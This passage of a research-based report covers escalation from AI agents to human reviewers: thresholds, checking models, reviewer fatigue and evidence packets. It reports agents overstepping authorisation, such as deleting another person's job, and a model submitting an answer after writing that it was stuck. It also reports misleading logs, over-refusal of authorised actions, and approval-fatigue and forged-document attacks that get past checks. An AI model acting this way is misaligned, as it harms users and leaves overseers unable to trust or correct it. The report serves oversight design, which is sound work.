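DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how language models behave when they decide for themselves whether to escalate. They gave eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, four main tasks built from records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer. They also used a fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a side check.

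Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. In most trials it also received an accuracy signal, a sentence on how well a simple statistical rule predicted similar cases (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate it to a person.

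All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but some were much more cautious than others. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates. They call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. The last column below shows how many times worse than a review a mistake would have to be for that threshold to be the best one.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake, in reviews |
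|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The models had no information about costs in these trials, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a mistaken 2,000 euro payment costs as much as 100 reviews. Six of the models would let too many payments of that size through without review, and the other two would send most of them to a reviewer however safe they were. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than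 the smaller GPT-5-nano.

To measure calibration, the researchers looked at how often each model escalated without the accuracy signal. They then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate and treated it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Overall averages can hide miscalibration on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was underconfident by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overconfident by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments.

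The researchers then tested two models, treating a wrong answer as four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the best threshold 75%. They measured how often each model made the better choice by that standard. Qwen3.5-9B did so 62.0% of the time at first, 63.9% when the prompt stated the 4-to-1 ratio, 61.9% when the model could reason at length but wasn't told the ratio, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio alone, 73.2% with more reasoning alone, and 87.1% with both. Stating the ratio is therefore worth doing, but GPT-5-mini with both still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

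Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of escalating. On the standard prompts, the model made the right choice 100% of the time on all four main tasks, including the film task, which was not in its training data. Without the signal, its score fell to about 84%. It made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

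So the fine-tuned model had learned to apply the formula, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. In these trials that probability came from thousands of past cases with known answers, and a company has nothing similar for a supplier who changes banks for the first time. All the tasks were yes-or-no predictions with fixed, known costs, whereas a payment can be wrong in its amount, recipient or timing. The models are no longer current, so their thresholds are less useful to a developer than the method for measuring them.

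### The agent's own judgement or a separate check

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues for letting the agent decide when to escalate. Before each important action, the agent consults four layers of written rules, then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. The paper compares the agent to an employee who has absorbed the company's rules and follows them without supervision. An agent also has the fullest view of the task, including details that an outside check might never receive. But the paper acknowledges that a language model can reach different decisions on the same question, does not retain rules between sessions as a person would, and is vulnerable to text written to manipulate it.

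Pochampally found that every model asked the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged the same action in writing. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the gap may arise because an agent with tools could choose a different, safer action. Even so, a developer who tests an agent only with written questions will probably overestimate how often it will ask. Equivalent wordings of those questions also changed how often one model chose to act, by as much as 52.5 percentage points.

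An agent's report of its own uncertainty is weak evidence in the cases that matter most, because it comes from the same model that chose the action, reading the same documents. If the agent pays someone because it mistook a forged letter for a real one, the same mistake also raises its confidence in the payment. Text planted in the letter can raise that confidence further. An agent that reports a problem may well have found one, so a sensible design lets the agent's doubts trigger additional escalations but never lets its confidence override a fixed rule that requires escalation.

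OpenAI and Anthropic both use a separate model to check their coding agents' actions. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, and this pressures it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The checking model only has to decide whether the action should run. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where they needed no approval. The checking model reviewed the other 720 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections, and the other 3 reached the user.

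Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checking model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and a forged document can't reach the checker directly. When Anthropic included that material, the checker did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If the checker rejects three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and escalates to a person.

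Both systems still let bad actions through. OpenAI's checker missed about 10% of artificial test cases in which the agent went too far, and testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real cases, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic's figures also show that setting any threshold involves a trade-off between missing bad actions and blocking ordinary ones. Its fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

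False alarms could overwhelm the reviewers. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 106 workplace decisions, many based on real incidents. The models wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe actions but wrongly held back 28.1% of the authorised ones. For example, 24 of the 30 configurations stopped a debt notice that signed checks had confirmed was lawful and correct, perhaps because it resembled a well-known scandal. If a checker held back good payments at that rate, the company would face about 560 false alarms a day, compared with 8 at Anthropic's rate. Ordinary payments are easier to judge than these scenarios, so the true number would probably be much closer to 8, but a company should first measure it on its own payments.

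A separate check is also less independent if it uses the same model. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated solutions by its own model 23 points higher than another model's. Using several models didn't help. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. For the changed bank account, a better check is to compare the new account number with the one on file, which doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. The agent must not be able to bypass whichever check the company uses.

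### Asking for help during long tasks

During a long task, an agent may also discover that it lacks a fact that only a person can supply. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered a question only if it was about one of those facts. Four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the facts at the start, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

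The researchers also scored the agents' questions on precision (the share that addressed a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps the agent asked about). Their Ask-F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. OpenAI's models rarely detected the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its answer anyway.

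Agents have improved quickly since those tests. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts. Training may explain some of the gain. Trinh and colleagues had already shown that rewarding a smaller model for asking relevant questions improved both its questions and its results, including on a type of task it had not trained on. But two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks are public, so some developers may have trained on similar ones.

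Noticing a missing fact is different from recognising that an action needs permission. The agent with the forged letter has every fact it needs to make the payment, so a high score on HiL-Bench is little reason to expect it to stop. But agents do pause without being told to. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic found Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

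The best time for an agent to ask questions is usually after some investigation but before acting. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written task. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested two models on 100 software projects each. Both did better when they studied the client's materials and asked all their questions before writing code than when they could keep asking as they worked.

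Escalating too late can leave the reviewer little chance to fix the problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao. An AI agent handled some of the chats, and either a monitoring algorithm or the worker could trigger a handover. Workers maintained the quality of service when the algorithm passed them a problem that the agent could not solve. They did much less well when the handover came after the customer was already frustrated, partly because they put less effort into those chats. Workers who chose to step in earlier limited the damage. In the payment example, the company could escalate when the agent first tries to change the supplier's stored account number, perhaps weeks before an invoice is due, so that the reviewer has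 time to contact the supplier.

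## Reviewer capacity, routing and waiting

The escalation threshold of 0.99 for a 2,000 euro payment assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that reviewers miss a share m of the wrong actions they see. Escalating an action then costs c_l for the review plus, on average, (1 − p) × m × c_w for the mistakes that get past the reviewer. Acting without review still costs (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating is cheaper when

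c_l < (1 − p) × (1 − m) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/((1 − m)c_w).

If reviewers miss half of the wrong payments, the threshold for a 2,000 euro payment falls to 1 − 20/1,000 = 0.98. A payment of that size that is 98.5% likely to be right has an expected loss of 30 euros. Spending 20 euros to review it would be worthwhile if the reviewer caught every error, but not if the reviewer missed half, because the review would then prevent only 15 euros of the expected loss.

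The threshold is lower because each review is worth less, not because the agent has become safer. The company reviews less and loses more money overall. If it reviews every payment above a fixed amount, that amount should double from 10,000 to 20,000 euros. If reviewers missed 99% of wrong payments, the threshold for a 2,000 euro payment would be zero. Before cutting reviews, the company should check whether it can improve them cheaply, for instance by putting the supplier's phone number on the screen.

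Reviewers also reject good payments. If they reject 5% of good payments and each mistake costs 40 euros in delays and apologies, the average cost of a review rises by about 2 euros and the threshold falls to about 0.978. The effect would be much larger for medical treatment claims, where a wrongful refusal can do serious harm.

### More escalations than reviewers can handle

The share that reviewers miss also depends on how much work they have. If the company's rules escalate 15% of its 2,000 daily payments, its three reviewers receive 300 cases a day but can carefully review only 180, at 7 minutes each. They could instead spend 4.2 minutes on each case, which is enough to compare two account numbers but perhaps not to reach the supplier by phone. If they keep to 7 minutes, the backlog grows by 120 payments a day and reaches 600 by the end of a five-day week. Even if escalations averaged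 exactly 180 a day, a queue would form, because reviewers cannot use a quiet Monday to check payments that arrive on Friday.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends converting a false-alarm rate into an expected number of cases before adopting that rate. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms if a company's agents take a million harmless actions. The review queue also grows whenever the agents do more work, even if nobody changes the rules.

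*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can develop long before any visible failure. A company that discovers its reviewers are overloaded only after a fraud may therefore find out too late. Queue length and the time reviewers spend on each case would give an earlier warning.

Medical studies suggest how much performance can change over a session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites research on breast scans in which the rate of correct recalls for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy scans correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In payment review,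 the first decline would mean more missed fraud, and the second would mean more good payments blocked. Neither study shows how quickly people checking invoices would tire.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when escalations wear the reviewer down. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe and the other 83 as dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should never run. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It escalated actions that scored at or above a cut-off and let the rest run.

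The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews reaches its capacity. After that, its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches a dangerous action 98% of the time on the 26th review, 50% on the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan then lowered the cut-off step by step, so that the guard escalated more actions each time, and counted the dangerous ones that got through. Some got through because the guard never escalated them, and others because a tired reviewer approved them. Escalating more reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's, so the total is lowest at an intermediate cut-off.

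| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan used a simulated reviewer, with no human participants, and assumed its fatigue curve. The main result follows from that assumption, because if reliability falls far enough with each review, extra escalations eventually do more harm than good. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real reviewers. The percentages are also specific to a weak guard and a deliberately difficult set of actions. They might be worse with real people, who make mistakes even when fresh, or better if the reviewers took breaks, which the simulated reviewer never takes.

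The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, extra low-risk ones could not tire the reviewer before the important cases. Escalating everything would then never let more dangerous actions through than escalating only some. A company whose payments are due the next day can sort its queue this way, but a programmer can't if the agent stops for an answer every few minutes.

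Some evidence supports reviewing selectively. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which people reviewed only the cases that an automated monitor had flagged. This improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, with false alarms held at 1%. The agents were secretly misbehaving in a test environment, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary work.

Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because a company eventually learns which payments were fraudulent and can check both its software and its reviewers against the facts. The company could then decide which payments to trust to the software and which to the reviewers, but its reviewers would still have only 1,260 minutes a day.

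An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 it did no better than the stricter guard. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

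*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a flood of escalations should automatically narrow what the agent may do or trigger a requirement for a second approver. Narrowing the agent's permissions seems better, because a second approver adds work when reviewers already have too much. Limits on repeated requests would also help.

### Choosing the right reviewer at the right time

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang and colleagues, whose system, FALCON, assigns each case to a person or a classifier based on the case and how many cases the person has already handled. In the simulation, the person's performance improves during a short warm-up, peaks and then declines. FALCON learns by trial and error to reserve the person's best performance for the cases that most need it, while keeping their share of the work within set limits.

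Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images. On the largest, its accuracy averaged 74.0% across all the ways of dividing the work, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method. On the other three, its lead was 0.9 to 1.5 points. It also did better when the simulated person's accuracy followed the real decline from 78% to 66%. But the model assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the person recovers only between sessions.

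A company may not know how quickly its own reviewers tire. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were right, so it doesn't have to assume a fatigue curve. It was more accurate than a standard method that doesn't account for time. This test again used simulated people, though some were based on the changing accuracy of real image labellers. The system needs feedback on the reviewer's decisions, and a company may not learn for weeks that a reviewer approved a fraud.

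When a person's accuracy drops, both systems give more cases to the software. That is sensible for labelling images, where either the person or the software has to answer. For the 48,000 euro payment, handing the decision back to the agent would remove the review. The company could instead hold the payment until a reviewer is fresh or give it to a colleague.

The best reviewer depends on the case. One reviewer may know the foreign suppliers well, and another may be good at spotting duplicate invoices. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case. It then divides a batch of cases among the reviewers to keep serious mistakes as rare as possible without exceeding anyone's capacity. It can learn from ordinary records in which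 only one person reviewed each case, whereas many earlier methods needed every reviewer's opinion on every case.

In a test on bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but in one of the six scenarios it was not clearly better than assigning cases at random. The gain depends on reviewers having different strengths that show up in past cases, so a team of three similar people would probably gain little.

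DeCCaF could also make good reviewers look bad, because the best analyst, if given all the hardest cases, may make more mistakes than colleagues with easier ones. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly assigning everyone some cases at random, so that managers can compare reviewers fairly and the system can detect changes in each person's accuracy.

### Getting more from each review

The company can also ask its reviewers fewer questions. If one supplier sends 12 invoices with the same new bank details, one phone call can verify the details for all of them, so the system should present them together. An "approve all" button for 12 unrelated payments would save clicks, but the reviewer would still have to check each payment. Grouping can also reveal a danger that reviewers could miss in separate requests. Tallam points out that an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send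 an email, but doing one after the other leaks the file.

Approving a plan goes further, since the reviewer sees the steps before the agent takes any of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the company's coding agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it does not show that they catch more dangerous actions, because a user may reject a safe plan for solving the wrong problem. A reviewer who approves a plan to "pay this month's approved invoices" also has not approved a bank account that changes halfway through, so the system still has to stop actions that go beyond the plan.

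A sandbox removes the need for many approvals by confining the agent so that its mistakes cannot affect anything outside. A payment agent could match invoices and prepare transfers in a sandbox, and need approval only to send the money. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because developers must configure each new capability, and that any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

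Besides allowing an action, blocking it or asking a person, the system in Tallam's architecture can also change the action's details, reduce the agent's permissions, delay the action until a condition is met, or undo it afterwards. For example, the system could automatically delay the first payment to any new account until the supplier has confirmed the change through its existing contact details. Reviewers would then see only the cases where the supplier did not reply.

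The company may eventually want to stop reviewing actions that reviewers always approve. Jarmak advises deciding this separately for each type of action, because a good record on one type is little evidence of how the agent will perform on another. For example, five hundred correct rent payments don't show that the agent can handle payments to new accounts. The company should also record what reviewers change. If they approve every payment but keep correcting the amount, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent still cannot work alone. Jarmak would permanently require approval for irreversible actions with wide effects, however good the agent's record.

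Randomly checking payments that the rules let through is a slow way to find rare errors. If 2 in 1,000 of those payments are wrong, checking 20 a day turns up about one error every 25 working days, even if reviewers catch every error they see. Jarmak suggests sampling more of the payments that the rules are likely to get wrong, such as those just below the limit, and then adjusting the results to reflect the normal mix of payments.

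A second reviewer makes a decision safer but uses more reviewer capacity. If each reviewer misses half of the wrong payments and their mistakes are independent, both miss only a quarter. Suppose the 48,000 euro payment is 99.5% likely to be right. The first review reduces the expected loss from 240 to 120 euros. The second reduces it to 60 euros, saving 60 euros at a cost of 20. For a 2,000 euro payment that is 98% likely to be right, the second review would save only 10 euros, which is less than it costs.

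The two reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. If the screen leaves out the old account number, both will probably miss the change, and a reviewer who can see a colleague's approval may check less carefully. Having the second reviewer phone the supplier without seeing the first decision would help. Each second review also takes the place of a first review of another payment. If 30 payments get two reviews, the team can cover 150 payments a day instead of 180.

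### Waiting and deadlines

While a payment waits for review, the company has to decide how much of the agent's other work to pause. Jarmak warns that if the agent carries on as normal, a reviewer may reject the disputed action after other actions have built on it. If the agent stops entirely, one doubtful invoice holds up the other payments. The company could instead pause only payments to the supplier on that invoice and block further changes to the supplier's details.

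Waiting can also cause technical failures. On one AWS service, an agent that is idle while it waits for a person can lose its session after 15 minutes, so developers need to run the wait in the background. A late approval may no longer be appropriate. If the supplier cancels the invoice on Wednesday and the reviewer approves the payment on Thursday, the system should reject the approval as out of date.

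Each request needs a deadline that leaves time for a second reviewer to act if the first doesn't respond. If a payment is due at 5 p.m., passing the request to a second reviewer at 4:50 is of little use. Jarmak recommends naming the person who owns the decision and making sure they can reject the action, ask for more evidence or restrict what the agent does. If requests go to a shared inbox with no named owner, everyone is likely to assume somebody else has answered.

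If no reviewer answers, the system can refuse the action, hold it or proceed. Refusing suits irreversible actions that the agent can propose again later. Holding keeps the request open, which is useful if a reviewer will be back in the morning, but it adds to the queue and the facts may change in the meantime. With either choice, the company might pay the supplier late. If the delay costs the company 100 euros and paying without review has an expected loss of 240 euros, waiting is cheaper.

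Proceeding without an answer makes sense only when delay is likely to do more harm than a mistake. An agent that detects a break-in at three in the morning might reasonably lock the affected account if nobody answers within five minutes, since an administrator can unlock it later. If payments went through by the same default, criminals could get past the reviewer by flooding the queue and waiting for the deadline. The log should record any action taken without an answer as unreviewed, because a reviewer's failure to respond does not count as human involvement.

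Jarmak accepts that emergencies can justify bypassing a review, but would record who authorised the exception, why, what it covered, what they knew at the time and what must happen afterwards. Without this record, staff may start treating routine busy periods as emergencies.

### Automated checks before the person

Using a model to check an agent's actions can also save reviewers' time. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit files inside the user's project without a check, since the user can inspect the edits and restore earlier versions. The model checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

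Anthropic gives the checking model more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or passwords that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing reviews or disrupting other people's work. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode would block that deletion. Auto mode also ignores users' broad standing approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

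When the checking model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if nobody is available to ask. Users can also list actions that must always go to a person, and Anthropic's documentation says these rules apply before the action reaches the checking model.

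Anthropic argues that auto mode saves attention for decisions that need it. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, so without auto mode, commands would often get a careless approval or no check. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the checking model caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

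Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, so they may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The figures also don't show how often sessions of each kind were flagged.

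Critics of automated approval can reply that it removes human review while keeping a person nominally in charge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a human in the loop helps only if they can independently see what is happening. In auto mode, the user never has to look at most actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that people who stop paying attention may eventually lose the skills to oversee the work. If the checking model then hands over to the user after a third block, they may have to judge an unfamiliar situation in the middle of a long task.

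Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks is also a poor way to find the most important decisions. Repeated blocks may mean only that the agent is stuck on something minor. A dangerous action that the checking model wrongly allows is not counted as a block and never reaches a person. The payment based on a forged letter could pass this way because it looks like an ordinary payment that the user asked for.

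Whether auto mode saves attention or removes review therefore depends on what it replaces and which actions still go to a person. Replacing a 38-second glance at a routine payment loses very little, but replacing a 7-minute review that includes a call to the supplier could remove the only check that would have exposed the fraud. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems, which for the paying company would include every change to bank account details.

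## What the reviewer is shown

The reviewer of the 48,000 euro payment has 7 minutes and an evidence packet. A good packet lets them decide for themselves whether the payment is right, not just whether the agent's account is consistent. A consistency check alone would not catch a competent forgery.

To reach an independent judgement, the reviewer needs to see the exact action, down to the account number. They also need the reason the system escalated it, so they know where to look first. They need the source documents, because a summary of a letter will probably leave out an odd spelling in the sender's address. They should also know what the agent assumed, what it looked for and didn't find, and what it could do instead. They need to know whether anyone can undo the action, since that affects how sure they should be before approving it.

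### Two packets for the same payment

| | Poor packet | Good packet |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay the supplier's invoice, 48,000 euros | Pay 48,000 euros to the new account, with the old account number beside it and the date the company last used it |
| Reason for escalation | Approval required | The bank account has changed since the last payment |
| Sources | The agent's summary: "supplier notified us of new bank details" | The letter itself, the invoice and the order |
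| Assumptions | None listed | The letter is genuine; nobody has confirmed this |
| Searches without a result | None listed | No message about the change from the supplier's usual contact |
| Alternatives | Approve or reject | Hold until the supplier confirms, pay the old account, or reject |
| Can it be undone? | Not stated | Only if the receiving bank returns the money |
| Phone number | Copied from the letter | Copied from the signed contract |

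Every statement in the poor packet could be true, and a careful reviewer could still call the criminal's number. The phone number in the good packet comes from a contract that the agent did not supply and cannot edit. The supplier's file would be a worse source if the agent can update it, because the forged letter may also have given a new phone number, which the agent could have copied into the file.

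Ordinary code can copy the payment details, account history and phone number into the packet, so the agent doesn't need to write those parts. The agent is the natural source for its assumptions and failed searches, but it can list only the assumptions it noticed. If it never questioned whether the letter was genuine, it won't report that as an assumption. A fixed checklist for each type of action can help. For a new bank account, the packet could always include a field for whether anyone has confirmed the change by phone, which shows "unknown" until a person records the call.

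### How people check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people look for errors in the work of a computer-using agent, which operates a web browser on someone's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, displays a running record, or trace, of its plan, its actions and its reasons for them, with summaries and screenshots.

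In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the cart when there were only two.

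Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and some did not follow up on their doubts. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand from the agent's real runs. Flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Citation was a short written account with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. Specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made, instead of following the order of events. Participants had to decide whether each finished answer was correct, and could still open the full trace.

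| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Specification showed them less of the process, so they had less to reassure them, but some found it confusing without that context. They went back to the full trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation.

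A full trace usually contains the evidence of a fault, but people miss it among so many routine steps. A summary is easy to read, but it mostly describes the plan, which may be fine even when the agent has carried out one step badly. In the case of the 48,000 euro payment, "Match the invoice, verify the supplier, update the account, pay" is a sensible plan, and the mistake is in how the agent verified the supplier.

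For the third study, the researchers tried to combine the benefits of both. Their new interface kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the passages and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with four shown in the original display and four in the new one.

People using the new interface took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong answer, down from 271. They judged 77% of all answers correctly, up from 73%, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful gain. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. These estimates are rough. The plausible range for the time saving includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

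The published averages also imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the original display. If payment reviewers responded in the same way, they would let the same number of frauds through and be more confident in doing so.

The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers had the new interface follow the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met. In a payment packet, a tick beside "supplier verified" should come from the record of a phone call, not from the agent. The interface's separate symbol for requirements the agent had found no information about is worth copying, because without it a reviewer can easily mistake "found no sign of fraud" for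 "checked and found it genuine".

Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have hidden a difference between the displays. The miss rate in everyday use may also be higher than the 11 out of 24 found here, since several participants said they would not normally make that much effort.

### Do explanations help?

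A natural response to these misses is to have the agent explain its decision. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an early field test with a language model, run in 2024 at MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. In the test, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some also saw a written rationale. The rationale made people follow the recommendation 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones.

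*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the team's later analysis of 3,002 screening decisions, found that people did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Adding rationales did not improve the quality of decisions, and may have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

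GPT-4 is an old model, and nobody can say for certain which proposals deserved to pass. Newer experiments have used questions with known answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation than when it was shown alone, but they were no more accurate. Much of the extra agreement seemed to be with wrong predictions.

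In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students choose treatments with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The drop was largest, at 12.4 points, among able students who had been suitably unsure of their own answers. Showing the AI's uncertainty did not prevent the harm. On the cases the AI got wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the AI gave probabilities for two drugs and by 3.1 points when it named only one.

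Because the AI was usually right, explanations still improved the students' overall accuracy by 3.3 points. That benefits someone choosing a treatment with the AI's help, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone reviews an agent, because a review prevents a loss only when the agent is wrong. Bad payments are so rare that a reviewer persuaded by explanations to approve everything would be right almost every time but stop no fraud.

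Some results are more favourable to showing explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. With the AI's answer alone, they got 48.5% right and corrected 27.5% of its errors. With the AI's explanation as well, they got 72.5% right and corrected 47.5% of its errors. Explanations written by experts helped less than the AI's.

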